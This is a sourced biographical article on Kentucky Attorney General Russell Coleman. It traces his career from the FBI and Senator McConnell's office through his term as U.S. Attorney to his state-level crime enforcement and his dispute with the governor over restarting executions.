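# Russell Coleman: from FBI agent and U.S. Attorney to Kentucky Attorney General

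## Career before 2017: the Justice Department, the FBI and Senator McConnell's office

Russell Coleman, a Republican lawyer, has been Attorney General of Kentucky since January 2024 and is officially the 52nd person to hold the office. He was previously an FBI special agent, legal counsel to U.S. Senator Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, a volunteer prosecutor in a county near Louisville and, from 2017 to 2021, the U.S. Attorney for the Western District of Kentucky. He has worked in both federal and state law enforcement, which have separate prosecutors, courts and criminal codes.

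### Who prosecutes crime in Kentucky

A U.S. Attorney is the chief federal prosecutor of a judicial district. The President nominates U.S. Attorneys, the Senate confirms them, and they serve as long as the President wishes. *Mission* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2016) lists three duties that federal law gives them: to prosecute federal crimes, to represent the United States in civil cases, and to collect debts that federal agencies cannot collect themselves. Kentucky has two federal districts. The western district covers 53 counties and includes Louisville, Bowling Green, Owensboro and Paducah, and the eastern district covers the other 67 counties and includes Lexington.

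Most robberies, assaults and murders break only state law, so state prosecutors handle them. In Kentucky, a commonwealth's attorney prosecutes felonies, the more serious crimes, and a county attorney prosecutes misdemeanors. Voters elect a commonwealth's attorney every six years in each of the state's 57 judicial circuits, which cover one to four counties each, according to FindLaw's *Kentucky District Attorneys*. The commonwealth's attorney is also mainly responsible for presenting evidence to the grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether to indict. Other states usually call this official a district attorney.

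The Attorney General of Kentucky is the state's chief legal officer. Kentucky voters elect one every four years, and nobody may serve more than two terms in a row. State law, which the office reproduces in *Kentucky's Attorney General*, makes the attorney general the legal adviser of every state agency and the state's lawyer in its higher courts. The office also handles lawsuits in which the state has an interest. In *Beshear v. Bevin* (2016), the Kentucky Supreme Court recognized that an attorney general may sue the governor over conduct the attorney general believes is illegal.

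The attorney general's powers in criminal cases are limited because commonwealth's attorneys have primary responsibility for prosecuting felonies. He usually needs a written request to step in, which can come from a local prosecutor. Under the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *May intervene or direct criminal proceeding on request of Governor*, it can also come from the governor, the leaders of the two legislative chambers, a court, a grand jury, a sheriff, a mayor or a majority of a city's legislative body. The legislature has removed this requirement for some offenses. For example, a law in force since July 2026 lets the attorney general investigate and prosecute insurance fraud alongside local prosecutors.

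Federal and state jurisdiction overlap. A man with a felony record who sells fentanyl in Louisville while carrying a gun has probably broken both federal and state law, so the U.S. Attorney and the local commonwealth's attorney must decide which of them will take the case. Much of the practical work of either office is making such arrangements with police departments and other prosecutors. Coleman had seen these arrangements from several positions before he ran a prosecutor's office.

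### The Justice Department and the FBI, 1998–2010

Coleman grew up in rural western Kentucky. He told the public broadcaster KET for its profile *For All Kentuckians* that he had wanted to join the FBI since elementary school, when he came across old picture books about federal agents in the library. He graduated magna cum laude from the University of Kentucky with a bachelor's degree in 1998 and went to Washington.

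Coleman began his career at the Justice Department, where he worked in the Office of the Attorney General from 1998 to 2001, according to BallotReady's *Russell Coleman*, a profile on a voter-information site. From 1999 he was briefing coordinator to two U.S. Attorneys General, Janet Reno and then John Ashcroft. A briefing coordinator assembles the papers an official needs before meetings, hearings and public appearances. Coleman had not yet gone to law school, so this was staff work rather than legal practice. He kept the job through a change of party in the White House, as Reno served under President Bill Clinton, a Democrat, and Ashcroft under President George W. Bush, a Republican.

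He then returned to the University of Kentucky and received a law degree in 2004. He joined the Kentucky bar and the FBI the same year. According to one secondary account, he also worked briefly as an assistant prosecutor in Kentucky's 13th Judicial Circuit while he waited for a place at the FBI Academy, but this job does not appear in the official biographies.

FBI special agents investigate federal crimes and give the evidence to a U.S. Attorney's office, which decides whether to bring charges. *Russell M. Coleman Sworn In As United States Attorney*, a September 2017 release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Kentucky, is the fullest official account of Coleman's time as an agent. He worked on national security, white-collar and violent crime cases. In the Indianapolis division he was also the back-up chief division counsel, standing in for the lawyer who advises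 agents on matters such as searches and warrants. He qualified as a crisis negotiator, the agent who talks to a hostage-taker or a barricaded suspect, and spoke to the press for the division. He was also temporarily assigned to the National Joint Terrorism Task Force, an FBI-led body that coordinates counterterrorism work among agencies.

In 2007 Coleman volunteered for a posting to Anbar Province in Iraq, where the United States was fighting an insurgency. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Former United States Attorney Russell Coleman* (2021), says he served in Ramadi, the provincial capital. The Department has described the posting as a temporary duty assignment during Operation Iraqi Freedom, the American name for the war. Coleman's campaign, in *Meet Russell*, describes it as a mission "to capture and kill terrorists alongside our troops". Neither description sets out his duties. The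 FBI later gave him its Combat Theater Award for the assignment. The official biographies list his posts and types of case throughout his time at the Bureau, but they do not name a single investigation. They are useful evidence of his training and the range of his work but offer little evidence of his results.

In 2008, Coleman developed a spinal condition that ended his career as an FBI agent. He recovered enough to walk again and moved into legal and political work.

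Accounts differ slightly on how long Coleman served in the FBI. The White House (2017) gave the dates as 2004 to 2010 when it announced his nomination as U.S. Attorney, and his law firm has used the same years. KET reported that he served five years, in Indianapolis and Washington. The Justice Department also lists the Louisville field office, so KET may have left out his last posting.

### Counsel to Senator McConnell, 2010–2015

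Coleman joined McConnell's staff in 2010, when McConnell was Senate minority leader. McConnell became majority leader in January 2015, a few weeks before Coleman left. Some later biographies describe Coleman as counsel to the Senate majority leader, which is accurate only for those last weeks.

A senator's legal counsel is a lawyer on the senator's staff. Much of the job is telling the senator and his aides in advance what the law and the Senate's ethics rules allow, for example on gifts, travel and the use of public money. According to his biography on the website of the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, Coleman advised McConnell and his staff on "a broad range of ethics and compliance matters" and worked on policy. The society notes that its contributors usually supply their own biographies.

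He also vetted candidates for federal judgeships. The President nominates federal judges and the Senate confirms them, but by custom the White House consults a state's senators before filling a trial court seat there. A senator's staff examines a candidate's legal record and background before the senator takes a position. The Federalist Society biography says Coleman vetted "successful candidates" but does not name them. Barack Obama, a Democrat, was President throughout these years, so McConnell could only influence the choice of judges for Kentucky.

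Accounts disagree about Coleman's title in McConnell's office. The Justice Department calls him legal counsel and senior advisor from 2010 to 2015, and the White House, in its 2017 notice, called him legal counsel for the same years. At least one secondary biography divides those years into three jobs and lists him as legislative director, the aide who manages a senator's work on bills, from 2013 to 2014. No official biography includes that title. He may have held it, since official biographies often omit posts, but legal counsel and senior advisor is the safer description.

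### The drug trafficking program

The best documented part of his Senate work concerns the High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas program, usually shortened to HIDTA. Congress created it in 1988 to help federal, state, local and tribal police work together in places that matter most to the drug trade. The Office of National Drug Control Policy, a White House office whose director the press calls the "drug czar", runs it. Counties are the units of membership. Local law enforcement agencies petition the director, who weighs four criteria, which the Congressional Research Service sets out in *High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas (HIDTA) Program* (2025):

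- whether the area is a significant center of drug production or distribution
- whether local agencies have already committed resources of their own
- whether the trade does serious harm there and in other parts of the country
- whether an adequate response requires a significant increase in federal resources

Member agencies share intelligence and receive federal funds, which can pay for police overtime, rent, laboratory fees, training, computer systems, investigations and prosecutions. Each region's executive board, which has equal numbers of federal and non-federal members, decides how to spend the region's money. Congress provided nearly $298.6 million for the 33-region program in the 2024 fiscal year, and in July 2026 the White House (2026) announced an additional $277 million.

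Hardin County joined the Appalachia High Intensity Drug Trafficking Area in August 2012. The program already included 28 Kentucky counties and also covers parts of Tennessee, Virginia and West Virginia. Hardin lies south of Louisville, where major interstate routes cross. It ranked fifth among Kentucky's 120 counties for methamphetamine production, and police had dismantled 68 laboratories there by 2011. Nelson County, next to Hardin, and Madison County, farther east, joined in September 2014. The number of laboratories dismantled in Nelson rose from three in 2011 to 29 in 2012. In May 2013 someone ambushed and killed Jason Ellis, a police officer in Bardstown, Nelson's county seat, as he drove home from work. WKYU reported in *Nelson, Madison Counties Added to Federal Drug Program* (2014) that the director of Kentucky's federal drug program believed the murder was drug-related.

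McConnell pressed for these additions over several years. In 2011 he invited the drug czar, Gil Kerlikowske, to Kentucky and then wrote to him in support of Hardin County. They spoke again in July and August 2012. In 2014 McConnell called Kerlikowske's acting successor, Michael Botticelli, about Nelson and Madison Counties, about a month before the decision. Coleman did part of the staff work behind these efforts. The U.S. Attorney's Office describes him as McConnell's liaison with Kentucky law enforcement on the effort to bring in Hardin and Nelson Counties.

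Coleman's contribution is hard to measure. His campaign calls him "instrumental", while the Federalist Society biography says he "helped". Neither the announcement of Hardin County's admission in 2012 nor McConnell's speech about Nelson County in 2014 mentions him, though politicians seldom name their aides on such occasions. Many other people also contributed. David Hale, then U.S. Attorney for the Western District, began the Hardin application after local police chiefs raised the matter with him, according to his office's announcement, *U.S. Attorney Announces Hardin County, Kentucky Designated A High Intensity Drug Trafficking Area* (2012). But the police chief of Elizabethtown, the county seat, credited McConnell with the decisive help in a statement that McConnell's office published and Vote Smart preserves as *Hardin County Included in HIDTA*.

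The Congressional Research Service notes that the program's evaluation system reportedly works better for a region as a whole than for any one initiative inside it, so it is difficult to tell whether membership reduced drug trafficking in the three counties. Coleman did get to know the state's sheriffs, police chiefs and drug task forces. In 2014 the Kentucky Narcotic Officers Association named him congressional staff member of the year, and the National Association of Police Organizations gave him an award for legislative staff.

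### Private practice and Oldham County, 2015–2017

In February 2015 Coleman, who had spent six years as an FBI agent, joined Frost Brown Todd, a law firm with an office in Louisville, and its public affairs subsidiary, CivicPoint. He became a partner in the firm. His practice covered white-collar criminal matters, government relations and internal investigations, in which a company or public body hires lawyers to find out whether its own people have broken the law.

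Some of this work concerned changes to Kentucky's criminal law. Coleman helped clients promote a first process for expunging certain non-violent convictions from people's records. He also worked on Senate Bill 120, a package of measures to help prisoners return to work and ordinary life after their sentences. Several groups were then campaigning for such changes as the Smart on Crime Coalition, whose wider aims included reducing the number of people in prison. Renee Shaw asked him about the coalition in early 2024, in the interview KET broadcast as *Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman*. He said he had argued for re-entry programs and for expunging non-violent felonies, and still did, but had never supported ending cash bail. He also said he believed in punishment and in isolating the most violent offenders, but wanted prisons and jails to do more to reform inmates before their release.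 He told Shaw he had supported legislation to end the disparity in punishment between powder and crack cocaine.

During the same two years he was a volunteer assistant to Courtney Baxter, the commonwealth's attorney for the 12th Judicial Circuit, which includes Oldham County, northeast of Louisville. Assistant commonwealth's attorneys prosecute felonies under the elected prosecutor's authority. The post gave Coleman state court experience in addition to his federal work, but he held it alongside a full private practice, and the official biographies do not record how many cases he tried. He evidently valued the connection, since he took the oath as attorney general in Baxter's office in January 2024, according to the *Mountain Citizen* article *Russell Coleman sworn in as 52nd Kentucky Attorney General*.

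Coleman was still working at the firm and volunteering in Oldham County when the White House announced on June 29, 2017, that President Donald Trump would nominate him as U.S. Attorney for the Western District of Kentucky. McConnell, by then the Senate majority leader, welcomed the choice and told the Associated Press (2017) that he had seen Coleman's "talent and drive" in his office.

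## U.S. Attorney for the Western District of Kentucky, 2017–2021

### Appointment and aims

McConnell had recommended Coleman for the post, and Rand Paul, Kentucky's other senator, supported him. Coleman thanked both men in *Resignation Letter of United States Attorney Russell Coleman* (2021). Trump formally nominated him on July 19, 2017, about three weeks after the White House announced the choice. The Senate confirmed him unanimously on September 14, and he took the oath on September 22. Judge David J. Hale, who administered it, had been U.S. Attorney when Hardin County applied to join the federal drug trafficking program.

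Coleman took charge of 82 people: 36 attorneys, 39 support staff and seven contractors, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office. The district had 2.2 million residents and two military installations. When he took the oath, he said that Kentucky was losing people to drug overdoses at the highest rate in its history and that Louisville faced an unprecedented rise in its murder rate. The city had a record 117 homicides in 2016 and 107 in 2017, according to Louisville Public Media's *Louisville's 2017 Homicide Count Ranks Among The Highest On Record* (2018).

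In a 2018 interview, WDRB's *US Attorney declares war on gangs, guns and drugs in Louisville*, Coleman said that gangs were driving the city's murders and that drug sales paid for the gangs. He proposed to "clear, hold and build", a phrase from the war in Iraq. In the first step, the only one over which a U.S. Attorney has direct power, federal and local investigators would take the most violent offenders off the streets. Police and residents would then keep the area safe, and churches and volunteers would help rebuild neglected neighborhoods.

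Coleman wrote about drugs and violence in two 2019 columns for the *Courier Journal*, Louisville's daily newspaper. In February he described watching an autopsy after a suspected overdose, and wrote that Kentucky could not arrest its way out of the drug crisis but that prevention and treatment alone could not end it either. In July he promised "a more muscular and visible response by federal law enforcement" to violence in Louisville, but again wrote that arrests alone were no long-term solution. He listed historic racism, which he said had put up barriers to inherited wealth and opportunity, among the problems the city had to address.

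### Moving cases to federal court

Much of the plan depended on taking gun and drug cases that state prosecutors could have handled. Tom Wine was then the commonwealth's attorney for Jefferson County, which includes Louisville. In the Department of Justice's *More Than 100 Defendants Charged Federally in 2018 Surge* (2018), he said that prosecutors from his office and the U.S. Attorney's Office worked out which jurisdiction could impose the maximum penalty. In July 2019 the U.S. Attorney's Office announced that one of Wine's assistants would also serve as a special assistant U.S. attorney, which allows a local prosecutor to work on federal cases.

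Federal law at the time allowed up to ten years in prison for a person with a felony record who had a gun. If the gun furthered a drug trafficking crime, the judge had to add at least five years to the sentence for the drugs. Armed career criminals, defined as people with several earlier convictions for violent or serious drug crimes, faced at least 15 years. Some repeat traffickers faced minimum sentences of 20 years or life until December 2018, when Congress cut those minimums to 15 and 25 years.

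The federal system also has no parole, while Kentucky's parole board can release state prisoners before their terms end. A ten-year federal sentence therefore usually means more time in prison than a ten-year state sentence. Because mandatory minimums bind the judge, prosecutors could determine much of the punishment before trial by choosing the court.

The office cited as an example a 33-year-old Louisville man with a long criminal record. He had been free on bond in state drug cases for two years when police caught him with a loaded pistol, several thousand dollars and a mixture of heroin and fentanyl packaged for sale. A federal court convicted him in July 2018, and he later received 20 years in prison and six years of supervised release.

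### Prosecutions and homicides

Federal firearms cases rose 60 percent to 152 in fiscal year 2018. By fiscal year 2019, gun prosecutions in the district were 67 percent above the 2017 level, according to *Project Guardian*, a December 2019 release from the U.S. Attorney's Office. If the office counted cases the same way both times, nearly all the growth came in Coleman's first full fiscal year, which began nine days after he took the oath.

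In Louisville, federal prosecutors charged 105 defendants in 2018 and 118 in 2019. The office credited all 223 to Project Guardian, a national program against gun crime, though Attorney General William Barr did not launch it until November 2019. A year earlier, the office had credited the 105 defendants from 2018 to Project Safe Neighborhoods, an older program. Federal agencies and Louisville police made more than 50 arrests and seized 13 firearms in two weeks of raids in the summer of 2019. Afterwards, the office put up billboards asking residents to report felons with guns.

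These figures show that Coleman delivered the increase in federal prosecution he had promised. However, they mostly count charges rather than convictions, and they do not show how many defendants were the "trigger-pullers" he said he wanted. The prior convictions of those charged in 2018 ranged from manslaughter to growing marijuana.

Louisville had 80 homicides in 2018, 89 in 2019 and 168 in 2020, according to police data that WDRB (2023) published. Earlier counts were slightly higher. Officials had counted 93 by December 20, 2019, and Coleman cited 173 for 2020.

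The annual totals are a poor test of Coleman's work because they cannot show what would have happened without it. They fell after the first large increase in gun prosecutions but rose again in 2019, when prosecutors charged more Louisville defendants than the year before. That December, Coleman argued, perhaps correctly, that the 2019 number would have been "considerably higher" without federal involvement and longer sentences, as WFPL reported in *Homicides and shootings are up in Louisville, but officials say coordinated efforts are working* (2019).

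The pandemic and months of unrest in 2020 make the comparison even harder. Murders rose by nearly 30 percent nationwide that year, according to the FBI, and Louisville's increase was much steeper. When he left office, Coleman told WDRB that whoever held his job should take responsibility for the violence.

His methods had broadened by then. In January 2020 he invited religious and business leaders to a private meeting on violent crime. WFPL's *U.S. Attorney seeks solutions to Louisville violence with summit* quoted him on "systemic racism" and on broken relationships in the city. One speaker, the John Jay College of Criminal Justice criminologist David Kennedy, had developed Group Violence Intervention. In this approach, police and community members directly warn the small groups behind much of a city's violence about the consequences of further shootings, and offer help to members who stop.

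Coleman announced in October 2020 that Louisville would adopt the method. The city had already recorded 137 homicides and 493 nonfatal shootings that year, according to Louisville Public Media's *In a year of record homicides, city launches new approach to reducing violence* (2020). He left office less than three months later, too soon to see any results. As attorney general, he later set up a state prosecution team for the city.

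Carjackings had also jumped, from four in July 2019 to more than 30 in July 2020, and in August Coleman announced a federal task force to investigate them, WDRB reported.

### Work outside Louisville

Coleman visited all 53 counties in the district, finishing in late 2019. His most lasting change outside Louisville was probably the Bowling Green office he opened in February 2020. Federal prosecutors had been commuting two hours from Louisville and using an unstaffed room in the Bowling Green courthouse. The new office was the city's first with full-time federal prosecutors, and it needed approval from the Justice Department and ultimately Congress.

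The Bowling Green office opened with a special assistant from the county attorney's office and one full-time prosecutor, and Coleman planned to hire a second that year. Tommy Loving, director of the local drug task force, said in the U.S. Attorney's Office announcement, *U.S Attorney Russell Coleman Opens Bowling Green Office*, that he had asked for such an office many times over 20 years. Coleman also added staff in Paducah, in the far west of the state.

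In March 2020 Kentucky's two U.S. Attorneys, the FBI and the state attorney general's office formed a task force against coronavirus fraud. Its targets included fake cures, false charities and price gouging. The U.S. Attorney's Office wrote in *Federal and State Officials Launch Kentucky Coronavirus Fraud Task Force* that the members had agreed to investigate credible leads however small the loss. Daniel Cameron, whom Coleman succeeded in 2024, was then the state's attorney general.

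In February 2020, Coleman also joined a working group on police recruitment and training for the President's Commission on Law Enforcement and the Administration of Justice, which Trump had ordered to study American policing. He was one of more than 150 working group members under 17 commissioners. The Department of Justice's *President's Commission on Law Enforcement and the Administration of Justice Final Report* (2020) opens with a notice that the Department and the commission's officers had broken the federal law on advisory committees. Among other failures, they had not ensured a fair balance of viewpoints or given timely notice of meetings. Working group members such as Coleman were not responsible for these failures.

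### The 2020 protests

On March 13, 2020, Louisville police shot and killed Breonna Taylor, a 26-year-old emergency medical technician, in her apartment. They had forced their way in with a search warrant for a drug investigation. Her boyfriend fired at them and hit an officer in the leg; his lawyer said he thought robbers were breaking in. Large protests began in the city in late May, after a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd.

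Coleman responded on June 4 with *Statement from United States Attorney Russell Coleman* (2020). He wrote that two groups had emerged over six nights: people "forcefully and peacefully demanding that their voices be heard" and criminals who used the protests as cover. He said officials had a duty to protect the protesters, and he promised federal action against those who looted pharmacies, broke into gun shops, carjacked vehicles or shot at police. The statement referred to "recent confusing loss of life here at home" but did not name Taylor.

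Two weeks later his office announced charges against seven people over events between June 1 and June 3. Four faced charges of conspiring to burgle pharmacies for controlled substances, one of carjacking, and two of having guns despite felony records. The maximum sentences were ten years for the burglary and gun charges and 15 for carjacking, according to the office's release, *Louisville Riot Activity Results in Multiple Federal Indictments* (2020). Six of the seven lived in Louisville and the other was from Memphis, so these cases offer little support for the idea that outsiders caused the trouble. ATF, the federal firearms bureau, reported that later indictments brought the number of defendants to 11.

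The unrest returned in September, when a state grand jury charged one officer with endangering Taylor's neighbors but did not charge anyone with killing her. A gunman wounded two police officers that night. Coleman's office charged a Louisville man with civil disorder, a federal crime, and the man also faced state charges over the shooting. In *Statement From U.S. Attorney Russell Coleman* (2020), Coleman warned anyone who used lawful protest as cover for harming the city to "be prepared to stare down a federal judge".

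The Louisville cases were part of a national campaign under Barr. Later that year, the Department of Justice announced that more than 300 people faced federal charges over crimes during demonstrations. Much of the criticism concerned other cities. Critics accused federal agents in Portland, Oregon, of overstepping their role, according to the Associated Press' *Prosecutors: Agents will probe crimes, not bust protests* (2020). In Pittsburgh, WESA's *'Pure Politics'? Questions Surround Federal Prosecution Of Local Protesters* raised the question of whether federal prosecutors had political motives for taking protest cases. In Louisville, LEO Weekly (2020), an alternative newspaper, argued that the city should not respond to its gun violence with more police or militarized police.

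Coleman responded that his cases had nothing to do with speech. When his office charged another man over a pharmacy burglary, he asked what looting a neighborhood drugstore had to do with protected speech seeking change in policing, and answered "nothing", the Department of Justice reported. That was fair as a description of the June charges, since none was for protesting. It explains less well why the cases belonged in federal court, because burglary, carjacking and illegal gun possession are also state crimes. Louisville police had already arrested the carjacking defendant on state charges.

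### The inquiry into Breonna Taylor's death

Wine withdrew from the Taylor case because his office was prosecuting her boyfriend, and Cameron's office took over the state's review. On May 20, 2020, Louisville Mayor Greg Fischer said Coleman's office would also review the police department's investigation. The FBI's Louisville office announced its own inquiry the next day, according to WDRB (2020).

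Coleman's office seems to have played little or no part after that. WDRB reported in January 2021 that the office "was not involved" in the case. Coleman may have begun a review that others took over, or the mayor may have been describing a plan that changed. Federal prosecutors brought no charges over Taylor's death while he was in office.

In August 2022 the Justice Department charged four current and former officers. Prosecutors accused three over a false statement used to obtain the warrant and the fourth, Brett Hankison, of firing blindly into the apartment. *Current and Former Louisville, Kentucky Police Officers Charged with Federal Crimes* (2022) states that two lawyers from the Department's Civil Rights Division handled the cases with a prosecutor from Kentucky's eastern district. It does not explain why the western district, where the shooting took place, had no prosecutor on the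 team.

A jury later convicted Hankison, and a judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison. In 2026, more than five years after Coleman left federal office, the Justice Department asked a court to dismiss the case against two of the officers it had accused over the warrant, according to CBS News' *DOJ moves to dismiss criminal case against ex-police officers*.

### Resignation

Coleman submitted his resignation on January 11, 2021, effective January 20, when Joe Biden became President. U.S. Attorneys commonly leave when the presidency passes to the other party, as WKYU noted in *US Attorney Russell Coleman resigns effective Jan. 20*.

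In his letter, he regretted leaving unsolved the murder of Bardstown police officer Jason Ellis and the 2015 disappearance of Crystal Rogers, both in Nelson County. He asked the next administration to give both cases priority. He also wrote that prosecutors and police had to build better relations with communities that felt "under-protected and over-enforced".

Five days before he resigned, a crowd of Trump's supporters stormed the U.S. Capitol, where Coleman had worked for McConnell. He wrote that, like fellow U.S. Attorneys, he was "shocked, appalled, and saddened" by the "violent mob", and that he hoped "each and every perpetrator" would face justice. He told WDRB that he had often spoken with one of the Capitol Police officers who died in the days after the attack. In his letter, he thanked the White House for the opportunity to serve and did not discuss Trump's part in the events of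 that day.

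## Election as attorney general and criminal enforcement since 2024

### The 2023 election

After leaving federal office, Coleman returned to Frost Brown Todd as a partner. In May 2022, Cameron announced that he would run for governor instead of seeking a second term as attorney general. Two days later, Coleman became the first candidate to enter the race to succeed him. In his launch video, he said Kentucky families were "under attack" from violent crime, drugs and child predators. The public radio station WEKU (2022) reported that he also said his priority as U.S. Attorney had been the same as Trump's.

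No other Republican ran. The Democratic candidate was Pamela Stevenson, a state representative from Louisville and retired Air Force colonel. In an interview with Louisville Public Media (2022), she promised to work on ending the opioid epidemic, to stop price gouging at gas pumps and to keep "extreme laws in Frankfort", the state capital, from taking away people's freedoms. Coleman campaigned mainly on violent crime, over which the attorney general has less direct power than over price gouging. The state's Fraternal Order of Police endorsed Coleman. Governor Andy Beshear, a Democrat, and the state AFL-CIO, a labor federation, endorsed Stevenson.

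Coleman won on November 7, 2023, by 752,692 votes to 544,748, or 58 percent to 42. He carried 117 of the state's 120 counties, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Russell Coleman*), but lost the congressional district that covers most of Louisville by 63 percent to 37. The same day, voters reelected Beshear, a former attorney general, over Cameron, so Kentucky had a Democratic governor and a Republican attorney general when Coleman took office in January 2024.

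Coleman announced on June 25, 2026, that he would seek reelection in 2027. He made the announcement in Oldham County, where he had once been a volunteer prosecutor, and said his campaign was starting with $500,000. The news site Kentucky Lantern (2026) reported that no Republican has won a second term as attorney general of Kentucky and that nobody else had yet entered the race.

### Violence in Louisville

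Coleman set four priorities when he took office: reducing violence in Louisville, helping local prosecutors, fighting public corruption and combating child exploitation. To address the violence in Louisville, he created the Violent Crime Reduction Team, which he and local officials announced in October 2024. The team began with two prosecutors and a detective in a new downtown office and later gained a third prosecutor. Louisville Mayor Craig Greenberg's office and the county's court clerk helped secure the office space, according to a release that ClayCoNews published.

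The team depends on local cooperation because the attorney general usually needs a request to prosecute a felony. Gerina Whethers, the commonwealth's attorney for Jefferson County, joined Coleman in announcing the team and works with it. Coleman also planned to have its prosecutors sworn in as federal prosecutors so they could bring charges in either system. He told WDRB they would ask which law could keep an offender out of the community "for the longest period of time". Federal and local prosecutors in Louisville had made the same comparison when he was U.S. Attorney.

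The team focuses on nonfatal shootings and on convicted felons who illegally possess handguns. Coleman calls its targets "trigger pullers", a label that fits the shooting cases better than the possession cases. One defendant was charged with possessing a handgun as a convicted felon, fleeing police and two traffic violations, according to WDRB, but none of those charges involves firing a gun.

The team had obtained 20 indictments by mid-December 2024, about two months after the announcement, and 115 by the end of 2025. Coleman's office notes in its announcements, one of which Marshall County Daily reported, that the charges in an indictment are only allegations.

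Much less information is available about convictions. The team tried its first two jury cases in 2025, but when WDRB interviewed Coleman that December, it did not report the verdicts or the number of guilty pleas. Felony cases often take more than a year, so many of the 115 were probably still open.

The team also obtained few indictments compared with the violence in Louisville, averaging about eight a month through the end of 2025. In 2020, an exceptionally violent year, the city had roughly 50 nonfatal shootings a month. Even if violence had fallen a good deal by 2024, three prosecutors could handle only part of it. Police, federal prosecutors and Whethers's much larger office were working on the same problem, so it would be hard to judge the team's effect from a change in the city's crime totals. In the 2024 interview, Coleman called law enforcement "a local matter" and the Louisville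 police "the critical institution."

### Help for police and prosecutors, and public corruption

Coleman has said he is proudest of his office's grant program that gives police officers body armor. About 20 percent of Kentucky's officers had no usable armor before it began. The legislature allocated $15 million to the program in 2024. The program has since supplied more than 2,000 vests, though that total does not show how many officers still need one. Coleman wants to add shields, helmets and ballistic plates.

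Coleman has helped local prosecutors mainly by taking on cases or supporting the lawyers who try them. In October 2025 the Kentucky Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for killing three-year-old Trinity Randolph and her father in Louisville. The court found that the trial judge should have declared a mistrial because a juror had committed perjury. Coleman promised to support the prosecutor in the case and said he looked forward to a new conviction.

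His work on public corruption has been much less visible. WDRB's reports on his interviews at the end of 2024 and 2025 do not mention a corruption case. Such investigations can remain secret for years, so the office may not have neglected them, but there is little evidence to show whether he has kept the promise. Kentucky Lantern reported that Coleman visited the White House in May 2026 to meet with Vice President JD Vance and other attorneys general about fraud and abuse in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. That subject is related, but health care providers, rather than public officials, commit much of the fraud.

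### Child exploitation and drug prevention

Coleman has pursued child exploitation through both criminal law and civil suits over children's safety online. His office has defended House Bill 207, a 2024 state law that extends child sexual abuse offenses to computer-generated images. The law addresses software that can now produce realistic images of abuse without anyone photographing a child.

Kentucky's law also raises a constitutional question. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that merely appeared to show minors, holding that it was too broad because it covered material that was neither obscene nor made by abusing a real child. States may still punish obscene images, so the reach of Kentucky's law may depend on whether the images in a particular case meet the legal test for obscenity.

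Coleman has also directed money from Kentucky's settlements with opioid companies to drug prevention. In 2024 he began a $3.6 million statewide program for young people, which was to pay for advertising, school programs and other prevention work. Better Without It, a campaign that began in 2025, uses social media influencers to encourage people aged 13 to 26 to stay off drugs. The University of Louisville, the University of Kentucky and Western Kentucky University are partners in the campaign. His office also pressed for emergency controls on "designer Xanax", a pill that officials had linked to about 50 deaths in a year.

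Drug overdoses killed 1,984 people in Kentucky in 2023, more than 9 percent fewer than the year before. The decline came before Coleman took office, and he told WDRB in December 2024 that he was frustrated it had not been larger. It will be hard to tell from later totals whether the prevention campaign works, because most Americans who die of overdoses are older than the people it targets.

### The dispute over executions

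Kentucky has the death penalty but has carried out three executions since 1976 and none since 2008, according to ABC News' *Kentucky judge declines, for now, to lift ban on executions*. Coleman has tried to restart executions since his first months in office. He is now seeking the execution of Ralph Baze, who killed Powell County Sheriff Steve Bennett and Deputy Sheriff Arthur Briscoe in 1992 and has been on death row for more than 30 years.

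The pause resulted from a lawsuit that Baze and other prisoners brought in 2006. They argued that the state had written its execution protocol without following the formal process for making regulations. The Kentucky Supreme Court agreed in 2009. The Department of Corrections issued regulations the next year, and the prisoners challenged those too. They objected that the rules offered no single-drug injection and did too little to prevent the execution of people who were intellectually disabled or insane. Judge Phillip Shepherd of Franklin Circuit Court then issued a temporary injunction, which still blocks executions.

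The rules have changed several times since then, according to a history of the case by the Death Penalty Information Center, a research group that has often criticized how states use capital punishment. The department abandoned a two-drug method after botched executions in other states, and new regulations took effect in 2018. That year the Kentucky Supreme Court also moved away from using a fixed IQ score to determine intellectual disability. In 2019 the Franklin court found the new regulations invalid because of how they dealt with intellectual disability, and it extended the injunction.

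In 2008, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Kentucky's method of lethal injection in a separate challenge by Baze, but that decision did not settle the state case.

In March 2024 Coleman asked Shepherd to lift the injunction. Shepherd declined for the time being, writing that the regulations had changed since 2010 and that the new ones might raise constitutional questions. The Kentucky Supreme Court left his decision in place that October. Coleman said the justices had sent his office back to the lower court to continue its efforts. David Barron, a lawyer for several of the prisoners, told WDRB that they had rejected an attempt "to rush to execute people" before the courts could decide whether the procedures were valid.

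Coleman then wrote to Beshear on June 17, 2025, that the law required the governor to sign a death warrant for Baze. Beshear refused ten days later and gave several reasons. A Franklin court had ruled that April that part of the protocol was unconstitutional, and the corrections department had to fix it. The injunction also barred executions. The department had no lethal injection drugs, and because they expire quickly, it could not seek them until the court lifted the injunction. At least two drug companies had told Kentucky officials that they would not supply their products for executions.

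Coleman argued in a December 2025 letter to a legislative committee that the unfinished change to the regulations concerned only prisoners with an alleged intellectual disability, which Baze had never claimed to have (Kentucky Attorney General's Office, 2025). This is a good answer to the objection about the regulations, but it does not resolve the injunction or the lack of drugs.

Whether Beshear can sign a death warrant therefore depends on what the injunction forbids. The governor orders an execution by signing a warrant, but prison staff carry it out, so a court could block the execution without blocking the signing. Beshear reads the order as covering both. "That part of the order prevents me from signing it at this time," he told WUKY (2025), a public radio station in Lexington. Coleman says the governor needs no further authority, and he asked the court to clarify the point. In the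 filing, which the law enforcement news site Police1 quoted, he accused Beshear of "hiding behind legal fictions and make-believe obstacles".

The legal argument reflects a disagreement about delay. Coleman believes that leaving the worst crimes unpunished for decades weakens the rule of law and prolongs the suffering of victims' families. He sent the legislative committee a letter from Lisa Briscoe Lally, the deputy's sister and the sheriff's sister-in-law, who wrote that she had felt Kentucky officials had forgotten the murders. Barron replies that an execution is irreversible, so the courts have to settle any doubts about the procedure first.

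Coleman is right that the case has taken an extraordinarily long time, but the prisoners did not cause all of the delay. Courts found legal faults in the state's procedures in 2009, 2019 and 2025, and each time the state had more work to do.

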